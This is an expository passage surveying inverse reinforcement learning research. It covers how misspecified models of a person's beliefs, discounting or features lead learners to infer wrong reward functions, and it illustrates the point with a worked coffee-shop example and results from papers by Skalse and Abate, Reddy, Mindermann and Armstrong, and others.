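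Steinhardt and Evans also explain why accurate prediction is a poor safeguard when people have long-term plans. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but if it is slightly wrong about how the task leads to the goal, it may score below 99 per cent. A learner that selects models by accuracy would then choose the one with the wrong values. Steinhardt and Evans consider it reasonable to object that the details of how the person works would reveal the goal, but they warn that simpler models have sometimes predicted better than models that seemed closer to the underlying mechanism.

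### A bound on the loss

How much can a learner lose by getting the person's world model wrong? The formula that Rane and colleagues use comes from Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, who studied a slightly different problem. Their learner receives demonstrations from an expert who acts in another environment, as when a self-driving car learns from someone driving a car with different technical characteristics. The learner tries to visit each state as often as the expert did. Viano and colleagues compare its performance with that of a learner whose expert acted in the learner's own environment. Measured by the true reward function, the difference is at most

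γ · Rmax / (1 − γ)² × max over s, a of Σₛ′ |T(s, a, s′) − T̃(s, a, s′)|

Rmax is the largest absolute reward, and T and T̃ are the two transition functions. The sum is the L1 distance between them for one state and action, and the formula uses the largest such distance. If a door opens with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other, the distance is 0.1 for "opens" plus 0.1 for "stays shut", or 0.2. Rane and colleagues apply the formula to beliefs, with T as the true transition function and T̃ as the person's construal, the simplified version of the task that the person plans with.

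With γ = 0.9, Rmax = 1 and a distance of 0.2, the bound is 0.9 / 0.01 × 0.2 = 18. Rewards between −1 and 1 add up to discounted totals between −10 and 10, so two policies can never differ by more than 20, and the bound rules out only differences between 18 and 20. At a distance of 0.23 it rules out nothing. For Alice, who gives an open door a probability of 0 when the true probability is 1, the distance is 2 and the bound is 180. The bound is much tighter for shorter horizons. At γ = 0.5, a distance of 0.2 gives a bound of 0.4, while the largest possible difference is 4.

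A bound of 18 means that a modest disagreement about one action is enough to remove nearly all assurance, though the learner may lose less than 18, or nothing. Viano and colleagues show that the bound is tight, meaning that the loss can get that large in some environment. But the formula depends only on the single largest disagreement, so someone who is wrong about a door she will never use gets the same bound as someone who is wrong about her own front door.

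Rane and colleagues conclude from the formula that an observer with an inaccurate estimate of the person's transition function may "drastically mis-estimate" the reward function. The formula doesn't establish this, because it bounds performance, not the error in the reward function. It also assumes that the expert correctly understands an environment that really differs from the learner's, whereas Alice misunderstands the environment she shares with the learner. A learner that matched her visits there would drink the same coffee and do as well as she does. The false reward function causes its additional harm in situations Alice never demonstrated, such as choosing a caterer for her birthday party.

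When the expert's environment differs from the learner's, the learner may have no policy that reproduces the expert's visits, and this failure can warn it of the mismatch. The learner gets no such warning from Alice's visits, because they took place in its own environment and it can easily reproduce them.

Viano and colleagues also propose a remedy: training the learner for the worst transition function within a set distance of its own, instead of relying on a single one. In their experiments, this learner performed more steadily than the standard method when the environments differed. The approach limits the damage from a mismatch, but it doesn't reveal what the expert's world was like or what a person like Alice believes.

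### What unlimited data cannot guarantee

Skalse and Abate (2023) assume unlimited data and ask what a learner with a wrong behavioural model would infer. The person uses a behavioural model g to turn a true reward function R* into a policy. The learner assumes a model f and infers a reward function R′ that explains the policy, so that f(R′) = g(R*). Each model includes a transition function and a discount. The learner succeeds if R′ and R* always have the same optimal policies. A stricter test requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

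Some wrong assumptions are harmless. A learner that uses the Boltzmann rule with the wrong β still ranks all policies correctly in the end. This fits the first coffee example, where β affected only how fast the learner became confident. The Boltzmann learner also recovers the right optimal policies from anyone who takes every action with some probability and the best actions with the highest probability. But a learner that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no misspecification.

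Assuming the wrong transition function can lead the learner to the wrong optimal policies. Skalse and Abate let a reward depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action. Two reward functions can therefore agree on the expected reward of every action under a transition function T₁ but divide it differently among the possible outcomes. Nearly every sensible behavioural model based on T₁ predicts the same policy for both, because only the expectation affects the value of an action. Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner's model predicts the same policy for any two rewards that agree in this way under T₁, and the person's model does so under a different function T₂, then the learner has no guarantee of recovering the right optimal policies in any environment. The result covers optimal, Boltzmann and maximal-causal-entropy behaviour.

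A variant of the coffee example with illustrative numbers shows why. Suppose the bakery sometimes sells out. Alice correctly believes that it has coffee 51 per cent of the time, while the learner assumes 50 per cent. A trip to the bakery is worth 2 to her if it has coffee and 0 if it doesn't, and a trip to the fast-food place is worth 1.5. The bakery's expected value to her is 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so she usually goes for fast food.

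Suppose the learner works out the 1.02 from how often she goes to each place. It then needs a reward for coffee and a reward for no coffee that average 1.02 at even odds. Both 2.04 and 0 and 102.04 and −100 meet this condition, and her behaviour fits both pairs equally well. Now suppose the learner discovers that the odds are really 51 per cent and keeps the rewards it has inferred. With the second pair, a walk to the bakery is worth 0.51 × 102.04 − 0.49 × 100 = 3.04, and the learner decides that Alice would be better off going there. If the disagreement about the odds were smaller, more extreme rewards would produce the same reversal. In this example, the ambiguity in the rewards is harmless until the learner corrects its world model, and then it leads to a wrong decision.

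The result for the discount depends on potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount and Φ is any function that gives a number to each state. In effect, the person gets a bonus for entering a state and loses it when they leave. Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 1,000 for a shop and 0 elsewhere. Entering the shop adds 900, and leaving one step later subtracts 1,000, which is worth 900 at the time of entry, so the visit nets zero and doesn't affect behaviour. With the same added rewards but a discount of 0.91, the visit loses 10, and a larger Φ would make it lose more. Skalse and Abate prove that if shaping doesn't affect behaviour at the person's own discount, a learner that assumes any other discount can't be sure of recovering the right optimal policies. The only exception is an environment in which no action ever affects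 what happens next.

Steinhardt and Evans ran a small simulation of a related error, in which a person has nine days to finish a tedious task and finishes it on the last day. After six days, a learner that assumed noisy optimality assigned a very high probability to the person not caring about the task. When the person finished, the learner's estimate of how much they cared rose only to about where it had started, because it attributed the whole sequence to random noise. A second learner allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give immediate costs and rewards extra weight, which often leads people to put off things they care about. This learner never assigned a high probability to the person not caring.

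*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the learned reward function is not guaranteed to lead to similar policies, even if the two transition functions or discounts are close. In their previous paper, from 2023, Skalse and Abate had written that it presumably would. The 2024 paper measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 the two functions rank all policies identically, at 1 they rank them in opposite orders, and at 0.5 they are roughly unrelated. Under the same kinds of conditions as before, no guarantee tighter than 0.5 is possible, however small the error in the transition function or the discount.

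The 2024 paper also proves that if a behavioural model is continuous, as the Boltzmann model is, two nearly identical policies can come from reward functions that are almost 1 apart. Suppose someone values one shop 0.001 more than another. With β = 2, she picks it 50.05 per cent of the time. A learner that underestimates this frequency by a tenth of a percentage point will infer the opposite preference. Because the distance measure ignores the scale of rewards, this counts as a complete reversal, even though the person would hardly notice the difference between the shops.

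These are all worst-case results, so a single pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee, and some of the pairs are very implausible. Hardly anyone values a cup of coffee at 102.04 and its absence at −100, and a sensible prior would give that possibility very little weight. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidate reward functions may remove some counterexamples. For example, if only one transition carries any reward, the discount no longer affects which policies are optimal. Forbidding rewards to depend on the next state helps less than one might expect, because potential shaping can reintroduce an ambiguity that depends on the transition function.

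Any restriction must also leave the true reward function among the candidates. That may be feasible for a coffee order, but it is much harder for everything a person values. The theorems show that a nearly correct world model can't provide a guarantee by itself, so any guarantee has to rely on assumptions about what people value. They don't establish how often IRL fails in practice.

### When better models of people give better rewards

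Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They ask whether the inferred reward function improves as the learner's model of the person improves. They measure the error in the model by the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every action the same probability and grows as those probabilities move apart. They measure the error in the reward function by the squared distance between its inferred parameters and the true ones.

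Hong and colleagues begin with a negative result for continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel. For any set of demonstrations, one can construct a person who almost exactly fits the learner's assumptions, and who was most likely to act as demonstrated, but whose reward function the learner gets badly wrong. The squared error is more than half its maximum possible value. The construction alters the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data. They argue that this is unlikely to happen by chance, and they look for conditions that rule it out.

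Under those conditions, they prove that

expected reward error ≤ (2 / c) × average KL divergence between the true and assumed policies

where the average is over the states that the person visits. Halving the error in the model halves the ceiling on the error in the reward function. One condition is that the data single out one reward function. The other is strong log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards as the reward parameters change, with a curvature of at least c. As an intuitive illustration, they say that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never lead them to prefer vanilla.

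Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition, but report that many natural biases satisfy it. They tested the idea in small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, using simulated biases and one derived from human demonstrations. Small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward function. Experiments by Chan and colleagues, which Skalse and Abate cite, partly support this result. Wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred reward function, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

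Skalse and Abate object that the data almost never single out one reward function, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether log-concavity usually holds. They also criticise measuring error by the distance between parameters. Doubling every reward can move the parameters a long way without changing the person's preferences, while a reward function with very small values is close to its exact opposite, which represents opposite preferences. These are good reasons not to treat the linear bound as a general guarantee, but the experiments are evidence that the worst cases Skalse and Abate describe need not arise in small tasks with a limited set of rewards.

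Alice's case falls outside the conditions of the linear bound. Let the reward parameters be the values of the two shops. Since she thinks she can't reach the bakery, its value has no effect on what she does. The probability of her actions is therefore flat in that parameter, with no downward curvature, and the bakery's value can't be learned from any amount of data on these walks.

The error in the learner's model of her is also large. Given her true preferences, the model predicts that she will choose fast food 12 per cent of the time, but she does so 88 per cent of the time, a KL divergence of about 1.5. Her picture of the town differs from the learner's by only one door, but where she goes depends on that door. Hong and colleagues measure how wrong the learner is about a person's behaviour, and this error can be large even when the learner is wrong about only one of her beliefs.

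## Inferring beliefs and values together

The learner went wrong about Alice because it assumed she knew the door was unlocked. The obvious repair is to treat her knowledge as one more unknown. The learner puts a prior on the person's transition function as well as on the reward function, and updates both at once:

P(R, T̃ | D) ∝ P(R) × P(T̃) × P(a₁ | s₁, R, T̃) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, R, T̃)

T̃ is the transition function the person believes is true. Given T̃, the probability of the person's actions doesn't depend on the true T, because people act on what they expect to happen. The learner calculates the probability of a reward function by adding up the probabilities of all the pairs of reward function and T̃ that contain it.

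Alice has two possible preferences and two possible beliefs about the door, which makes four pairs, each with a prior of 0.25. Suppose that if she thinks the door is locked, she doesn't consider the bakery at all and always goes for fast food. The probability that she picks fast food on a given morning is then:

| | Knows the door is unlocked | Thinks the door is locked |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the bakery | 0.12 | 1 |
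| Prefers fast food | 0.88 | 1 |

After one fast-food visit, the probability that Alice prefers fast food is (0.88 + 1) / (0.12 + 1 + 0.88 + 1) = 0.63. After three visits it is still 0.63, whereas the standard learner had reached 0.998. It then falls to 0.56 after ten visits and 0.51 after thirty. A fast-food lover who knew about the door would still go to the bakery about one morning in eight, so a long unbroken run of fast food suggests that Alice doesn't know about it, in which case her visits are no evidence of her taste.

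The learner is no longer confident of something false, but it can't tell what Alice prefers. Even this result depends on how the learner thinks people act on a false belief. The earlier calculation assumed that Alice would sometimes walk to the door even though she believed it was locked, and would do so more often if she preferred the bakery. Under that assumption, her never trying the door is evidence that she prefers fast food, and the probability that she does is 0.65 after one visit, 0.70 after three and 0.96 after thirty. If Alice, like most people, doesn't walk to doors she believes are locked, the learner ends up confidently wrong again.

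The learner needs an observation that bears on her belief or her taste separately, which more mornings of the same kind won't provide. If it finds out after the third visit that she had been using the door for other errands all along, it can delete the right-hand column of the table, and the probability that she prefers fast food becomes 0.998. If it hears her say that the courtyard is locked, it can delete the left-hand column, and the probability returns to 0.5. Offering her both coffees at her desk would test her taste without involving the door. The learner could also tell her that the door is open and watch what she does. A single bakery visit would then lower the probability that she prefers fast food from 0.63 to 0.19, and three would lower it to 0.004.

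### Fitting rewards and expectations to one record

A learner with realistic candidates can't list the pairs in a table. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, set the problem up for the general case. They ask for three things at once: the reward function, the agent's belief about the dynamics, and the real dynamics. Leaving aside the starting state, the probability of the record is

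P(D | R, T̃, T) = Π π(a | s; R, T̃) × T(s, a, s′)

The first factor is the probability that the person chooses the action, which depends on the person's beliefs. The second is the probability of what happened next, which depends on the real world. Ziebart and colleagues had used one transition function for both factors.

The algorithm searches for the parameters that make the record most probable:

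1. It makes a first estimate of the dynamics by counting what followed each action in the record.
2. Using the current R and T̃, it computes the value of every action in every state, with a version of Q* that allows for noisy choice.
3. It turns those values into action probabilities with the Boltzmann rule.
4. It works out how the probability of the record would change if each parameter changed slightly.
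5. It moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that makes the record more probable, and returns to step 2.

Estimating rewards and transitions jointly lets the learner use choices as evidence about transitions nobody has observed. If a walker always goes round a wood, the wood may well be hard to walk through, even though no steps inside it were recorded. In the experiments, a simulated expert crossed a grid made from a satellite image, where a move succeeded with probability 0.8 on open ground and 0.3 in forest. The learner had to estimate 45 transition parameters along with the reward weights. It needed far fewer demonstrations than two rival methods that did not refine their estimates of the dynamics in this way.

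But the walker may just dislike woods, and the experiments did little to test whether the method can distinguish the two explanations. Herman and colleagues assumed that the expert knew the true dynamics, so T̃ and T were the same. This let the algorithm check the expert's supposed beliefs against what really happened, a check that fails for someone like Alice.

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show what can happen when the person's beliefs are freer to move. An action can look attractive because it leads to a high reward, or because the person thinks it leads somewhere better than it does. An algorithm that only tries to explain the actions will raise both. Wei and colleagues therefore add a term to the objective, which becomes the average over the record of

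log π(a | s; R, T̃) + λ log T̃(s, a, s′)

The second part rewards beliefs that fit what really happened, and λ sets how accurate the learner assumes the person's model to be. They tried three values on a five-by-five grid, with an expert who walked from one corner to the opposite one. At λ = 0.001, which they say corresponds roughly to the method of Herman and colleagues, the learner inferred that the expert believed diagonal moves were possible, though the real grid didn't allow them. These impossible moves tended to point towards the goal. The inferred reward was also less concentrated on the goal square. With rewards expressed as shares that add up to 1, the goal's true share was 1, but the learner gave it 0.21 at λ = 0.001, compared with 0.43 at λ = 0.5 and 0.41 at λ = 10.

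Wei and colleagues say that their prior eases the ambiguity "to some extent". It would not help with Alice, because the added term scores her beliefs only on transitions in the record. She never tries the door, so "locked" and "unlocked" get the same score at any λ. In regions without data, a large λ makes the method plan, in effect, against the worst dynamics that the data allow, which is useful for a robot trained on limited data. On simulated running and hopping robots, Wei and colleagues' two algorithms beat the existing methods in six of nine settings. However, those demonstrators were expert controllers, for whom a prior in favour of accurate beliefs is a good guess. Wei and colleagues leave the choice of priors for biased human demonstrators to future work.

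### A short list of possible mistakes

Another way to constrain beliefs is to allow only a few kinds of error. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe a person by a utility function, a belief about the state of the world, a discount rate, a noise level, and a type that determines how the person handles temptation. The learner starts with a uniform prior on each and computes the joint posterior from a few short walks. The person can be wrong about facts such as whether a shop is open, but not about how walking works.

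The paper models temptation as hyperbolic discounting. In its example, a reward d days away counts for 1 / (1 + d) of its face value. Someone who discounts like this takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100. A naive planner doesn't foresee such changes of mind, while a sophisticated planner does and acts in advance to avoid them.

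One of their walkers takes a longer route to a vegetarian café. The direct route would have passed a doughnut shop, and the longer one passes a noodle shop that is closed. At least three explanations fit. The walker may be avoiding the doughnuts, may be choosing almost at random, or may have wanted noodles without knowing that the shop was closed. The learner keeps all three explanations and tracks how they depend on one another. The walk is good evidence of a liking for noodles if the walker was fairly sure the noodle shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if the walker thought the shop was closed. This is the same dependence as in Alice's table.

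In another example, the walker ends up at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. Under a model that leaves out temptation, the best explanation is that the walker prefers doughnuts and the café trip was noise. The full model gives a probability of only 0.59 that the walker prefers the café, and that much uncertainty seems about right for three meals.

Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to rate explanations of similar walks by someone who knew the facts. The highest-rated explanations involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. This shows that the explanations available to the algorithm include ones that people find natural. It can't show that those explanations are correct, because the walkers were drawings on a grid and had no preferences.

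The approach works when someone can list the likely mistakes in advance, and the probabilities it produces are conditional on that list. If a walker took the long way round to avoid a former colleague, and the list didn't allow for that reason, the approach would wrongly infer that the walker likes noodles, is trying to resist doughnuts, or walks very erratically.

### Beliefs learned where the goal is known

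Reddy and colleagues first learn T̃ from tasks with known rewards, then hold it fixed and infer what the person wants in a new task. To learn T̃, the algorithm uses only the recorded states and actions, and looks for one set of beliefs, shared across all the tasks, under which the person's actions would have been close to the best available. It can't use the ordinary way of learning dynamics, which fits a model to observed triples of state, action and next state, because when the person's beliefs are false, the recorded next state isn't the one they expected.

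In simulation this works well. One simulated user, steering a point towards a target, believed that there was no inertia and that the arrow keys set the point's speed. In fact the keys changed its acceleration, so the user kept overshooting. The algorithm recovered both false beliefs exactly from 1,000 demonstrations on each of 49 tasks. In another test, the user had the arrow keys mixed up, and standard IRL failed to learn what the user wanted. The same IRL method succeeded once it used the beliefs that Reddy and colleagues had inferred. A variant of Herman and colleagues' method, which had to infer rewards and false beliefs together, did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

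In another experiment, twelve people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The flags could be in nine places, which gave nine tasks with known rewards. The players crashed often, and they played as though gravity were weaker than it was. The physics that best explained their actions ran more slowly than the real game.

Reddy and colleagues then used the inferred beliefs to help the players. Each time a player pressed a key, the program worked out where the player expected the craft to go and chose the action that would come closest to taking it there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). They also switched between thrusters more often, making 84 actions a minute with help and 18 without. Their agreement with "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25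 on a scale from 1 to 7.

These effects are large for such a small study, but they are weaker evidence about beliefs than they look. The assistance cut the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, and a slower craft is easier to land for anyone with ordinary reaction times, whatever they believe about gravity. Reddy and colleagues also mention that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler model because the full one is too much work. The distinction between a false belief and a simplified plan hardly matters for helping someone land, but it would matter for a learner that had to predict whether telling the person the facts would change what they do.

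The two-stage method also works only if the person's beliefs carry over from the known tasks to the unknown one. That is plausible for beliefs about the physics of a single game. To use the method on Alice, a learner would need to observe her on errands that had an obvious goal and took her past the same door. For most beliefs about medicine, money or other people, it is hard to find tasks where everyone agrees on the person's goal.

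### Values, planning and the limits of simplicity

Each of these methods adds something besides behaviour: a short list of mistakes, a set of known goals, or a prior that people are mostly right. Mindermann and Armstrong argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that some such addition is unavoidable.

They divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns the reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases, habits and false beliefs. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. They then assume, in the learner's favor, that it knows the environment and the person's policy perfectly, so it has nothing more to learn from observation.

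Even then, every reward function R is compatible with the policy π, because the planner p could be one that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. So the learner can't rule out doing very badly by the person's true reward function. Mindermann and Armstrong use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that for any policy the learner adopts, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest loss possible.

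A planner that ignores its reward function is a silly hypothesis, and one would expect a preference for simple explanations to get rid of it. Their main result is that it doesn't. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that produces them. Three silly pairs fit any policy. For Alice they would be:

- She wants nothing, and she walks where she walks regardless.
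- She gets a reward for doing whatever she does at each moment, and she takes the most rewarding action each time.
- She gets a penalty for doing whatever she does at each moment, and she takes the worst action each time.

Given the simplest pair that fits her behaviour, a short program can apply its planner to its reward function to produce her policy, and a few more instructions can turn that policy into any of the three silly pairs. Each silly pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair.

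The sign of the reward function is no easier to recover. Suppose a planner and a reward function together describe Alice sensibly, with all her tastes and weaknesses. We can negate every reward and replace the planner with one that negates its input before doing what the old planner did. The two changes cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and the new pair is only a few symbols longer. It describes someone who hates everything Alice appears to love but is just as good at getting it.

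Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the silly ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. Their evidence is that judgements of what counts as a mistake involve a great deal of detail. Irrelevant numbers can shift what people will pay for goods, and a complete account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Such judgements also vary between cultures and with the order in which someone hears the questions. The conjecture seems likely to be right, but the case against simplicity holds without it if the reversed Alice is about as simple as the real one, because simplicity then can't be used to choose between them.

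Complexity depends on the programming language, so the result holds only for languages in which the few operations above are short to write. All ordinary languages meet this condition. One could invent a language in which the sensible pair has a one-letter name, but choosing it to get the right answer would mean assuming that answer in advance.

Knowing how the person plans, and being unsure only of their beliefs, doesn't make the problem smaller in the abstract. Suppose the person plans perfectly and has any reward function that scores some states higher than others. If they believe that the action they take in each state leads straight to the best state, and that every other action leads to the worst, then their behaviour is optimal given those beliefs. Perfect planning combined with arbitrary beliefs can therefore explain any behaviour by almost any values. Favouring simpler explanations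 doesn't help either, because a short program can generate these beliefs from a record of what the person does. The optimistic diagonal moves that Wei and colleagues found are a mild version of the same problem.

In practice, though, beliefs are easier to pin down than an arbitrary planner, because people form them from experience. If Alice has ended up at the fast-food place a hundred times, she doesn't believe that the road leads to the bakery. An observer who knows what she has seen can rule out most absurd beliefs without knowing her tastes. Russell's original version of the problem allowed for this kind of evidence, because it included measurements of the agent's sensory inputs. Beliefs are easier to infer when people rate an AI system's behaviour, because the designers choose what to show them. If the video never showed the cup falling behind the counter, the learner can infer that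 the rater probably thinks it is in the cupboard, and that the rater likes tidy cupboards.

Inferring beliefs and values together still requires an assumption about how people form beliefs from what they see. Mindermann and Armstrong call assumptions like this normative assumptions, meaning ones about the reward function or the planner that observation alone can't supply. They don't conclude that value learning is hopeless. People often agree when they judge one another's preferences and mistakes, so they must share some normative assumptions, and a learner could in principle use the same ones. Designers therefore have to choose these assumptions and defend them, because they can't be derived from the data, however much is collected.

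### When behaviour does reveal a world model

Some recent theorems seem at first to support the opposite conclusion. The survey *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) presents a result by Richens and Everitt showing that an agent's causal model of its environment can be recovered from its behaviour alone.

The agent in the theorem makes a decision and receives a utility that the observer knows. The observer can intervene on the environment by fixing a variable, changing it in some chosen way, or hiding it from the agent. The agent knows which intervention is in force and responds to it. Its regret is the gap between its expected utility and the maximum it could have achieved. If the regret is at most δ under every such intervention, then in almost all environments that meet the theorem's conditions, the agent's responses determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility.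 The model's error is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

The observer looks for the point at which the agent switches from one choice to another. Suppose a doctor chooses between two drugs and wants only to cure patients. Drug B cures 30 per cent of patients. Drug A works only in carriers of some gene, and the observer wants to know what fraction p of carriers the doctor thinks it cures. The observer varies the share of carriers, tells the doctor the share each time, and sees that she switches to drug A when the share passes one half. At that point she must consider the two drugs equally good, so 0.5 × p = 0.3, which means she thinks drug A cures 60 per cent of carriers. By repeating this for one variable after another, the observer recovers the whole model.

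The calculation requires knowing her utility. If she also dislikes drug A's side effects and counts them as a loss of 0.1, the same switch implies 0.5 × p − 0.1 = 0.3, and she thinks the drug cures 80 per cent of carriers. An observer who knows neither her utility nor her beliefs has one equation with two unknowns. Levine, citing Mindermann and Armstrong, makes the general point that without further assumptions nobody can recover goal and model together from behaviour, even in principle. The theorem and the impossibility result are therefore compatible. In IRL the utility is what the learner is trying to find, so the theorem can't be used to infer beliefs unless the values are first known from another source, as they were for Reddy and colleagues, who used known tasks.

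The theorem also assumes low regret, which excludes people whose mistaken beliefs lead them to choose badly. An agent that does nearly as well as possible under every intervention must have a nearly correct model of the environment, so the observer extracts a nearly correct model too. Alice does badly when the door is open because, unlike the theorem's agent, she has not been told about it. A companion result by Richens, Everitt and Abel covers agents that pursue goals with many steps, even agents that usually fail. But it too recovers the environment's real transition probabilities, while a learner trying to understand Alice needs the mistaken ones she believes.

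Both results describe what an observer could learn from unlimited questions with exact answers. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments an observer would need if each one showed only a single action. Even a solution to that problem would be much easier to apply to AI systems than to people, because an experimenter can run a program thousands of times under altered conditions.

### People who change while the learner watches

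So far we have assumed that the person's beliefs are unknown but constant. But Alice may find out about the door later, and a learner that allows for changes in her beliefs can gain information from them.

To run the inference, Giles and Chan's observer simulates one student for each candidate reward function, who has that reward function and starts out knowing nothing. Before each demonstration, the observer predicts what each student would do at that stage of learning. After the demonstration, it raises the probability of the candidates whose students' predicted actions closely matched the person's. It then updates each student on the outcome, scored by that student's own reward function.

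In their most striking simulation, they built four reward functions that a fully informed Boltzmann agent would act on in exactly the same way, so no number of demonstrations from such an agent can distinguish them. But when the agent was still learning, with β = 5, the observer became almost certain of the right reward function after 500 demonstrations. Agents with different rewards can behave differently while they learn, even if they end up behaving the same way, and the observer saw them learning. On the five-by-five grid, however, learners revealed less than informed agents when both chose carefully (β = 10), though they revealed more when both chose carelessly (β = 2).

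The observer doesn't need to know exactly how the person learns. Giles and Chan varied a parameter between 0 and 1 that sets how far ahead the agent looks when it updates its estimates. When the true value was 0.5, the observer gave the correct reward function a probability of at least 20 per cent for any assumed value up to 0.8, compared with 4 per cent for guessing. This is encouraging, but the agent and the observer's model of it both used the same family of simple learning rules, and people may not learn that way.

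Several other papers drop the assumption that the person doesn't change. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies people who choose repeatedly among options and learn how much they like each one as they go. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) uses demonstrations to fit both a person's initial internal model and the rule by which that model changes, for instance as the person gets used to operating a robot remotely. *Inverse Online Learning* (2022) estimates a decision-maker's policy and how it changes over time, with a case study on whether to accept donated livers.

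Giles and Chan assume that the reward function never changes, so their observer must interpret any change in behaviour as learning. It would conclude that the listener who gave up jazz after a week had never liked it. But she may equally have loved it for a week and then grown tired of it, which is a change in what she values. A model with a drifting reward function and constant beliefs would fit her behaviour just as well.

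How a learner should treat someone's past behavior depends on which explanation is right. For example, a man might stop eating meat after reading a report on slaughterhouses. He may always have cared about animals and only now learned how farms treat them. In that case, his old meals were mistakes by his own standards, and the learner should disregard them. Or he may have known the facts already, and the report made him care. Then the old meals reflected his values at the time, and the learner has to decide whether to serve those values or his current ones. Standard IRL assumes a single reward function, so it has no rule for that decision.

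A later observation can sometimes show whether a person's beliefs or values changed. If the report turns out to be false and the man goes back to eating meat, the change was probably in his beliefs. If he hears that it was false and still won't eat meat, that suggests his values changed, though he may by then have learned other facts or lost the habit. This test isn't possible for changes that took years and had many causes. A learner could keep both explanations and assign a probability to each, as in Alice's table, but Mindermann and Armstrong's argument applies here too. How readily the learner attributes a change to new information or to new values depends on a prior that it can't learn from the behaviour.

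### Beliefs over a fixed list of states

Almost all of these methods let the person be wrong only about things the learner can already describe. Herman and colleagues give the algorithm the grid squares and actions, and let it vary only the probabilities of moving between squares. In Evans and colleagues' work, the walkers can be wrong about whether a shop is open, but they and the learner agree on which shops exist. In the Lunar Lander study, Reddy and colleagues drew 100 random settings of the game's seven physical parameters and looked for the mixture that best explained the play. They say that a model of the person's dynamics with many more parameters would need a better way of constraining those parameters than the ones they propose. Giles and Chan's students start out knowing nothing about what their actions will do, but they have a table with an entry for every state and action. Even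 the doctor's observer starts with the right variables and learns only how she thinks they are connected.

Suppose Alice knows the door is unlocked but stays away because she thinks the building is private and that walking through it would be trespassing. The joint learner's table has one column for her believing the door is locked and one for her believing it is unlocked. In both, a person who knows that a door opens is free to use it. While both columns remain, the estimated probability that she prefers fast food stays between 0.5 and 0.63. Then the learner observes her holding the door open for somebody else and correctly deletes the "locked" column. After three visits to the fast-food place, its estimated probability that she prefers fast food is 0.998.

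## Values that depend on features the learner does not represent

The learner misread Alice because it had no way to represent the belief that she would be trespassing. Reward functions can have gaps of the same kind. Most practical IRL, like Abbeel and Ng's method, writes the reward as a weighted sum of features that a designer has chosen:

R(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + … + θₙφₙ(s)

The learner infers the weights θ but can't add to the features φ. If the person cares about something that none of the features measures, no set of weights is right, but the learner will still return one.

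### A push away from the laptop

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee across a desk, and a woman pushes the arm aside because the cup is about to pass over her laptop. The robot has features for the cup's height and the length of the path, but none for the laptop.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, describe how a robot usually learns from such a push. It works out how the push would change the rest of its path, then compares the new path with the old one:

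θ′ = θ + α(Φ(new path) − Φ(old path))

Φ adds up each feature along a path, and α sets the size of the step. (Bobu and colleagues write the rule for costs, which are negative rewards, so their sign is reversed.) The rule assumes that the person prefers the new path because of a feature on the list.

Here is the update with illustrative numbers. The robot starts with a weight of 0 on height and −1 on length, so it takes the shortest path. The woman pushes the arm sideways, but it also sinks a little under her hand. The height total falls by 6 and the length total rises by 2. With α = 0.05, the new weights are:

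- height: 0 + 0.05 × (−6) = −0.3
- length: −1 + 0.05 × 2 = −0.9

According to these weights, she likes the cup low and minds long paths slightly less than before. On the next trip, the robot carries the coffee over the laptop again, but closer to the keyboard. If she then pushes the arm up and away, the height weight moves back towards zero. Bobu and colleagues show a similar case. Someone tries to keep a cup upright, but the robot's only feature is distance from the table. The standard rule keeps changing the table weight, and the arm's path oscillates.

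Keeping a probability distribution over the weights doesn't solve this. A Bayesian learner's probabilities must sum to one, so a push that fits every candidate set of weights badly still raises the probability of whichever set fits it least badly.

### Detecting a missing feature

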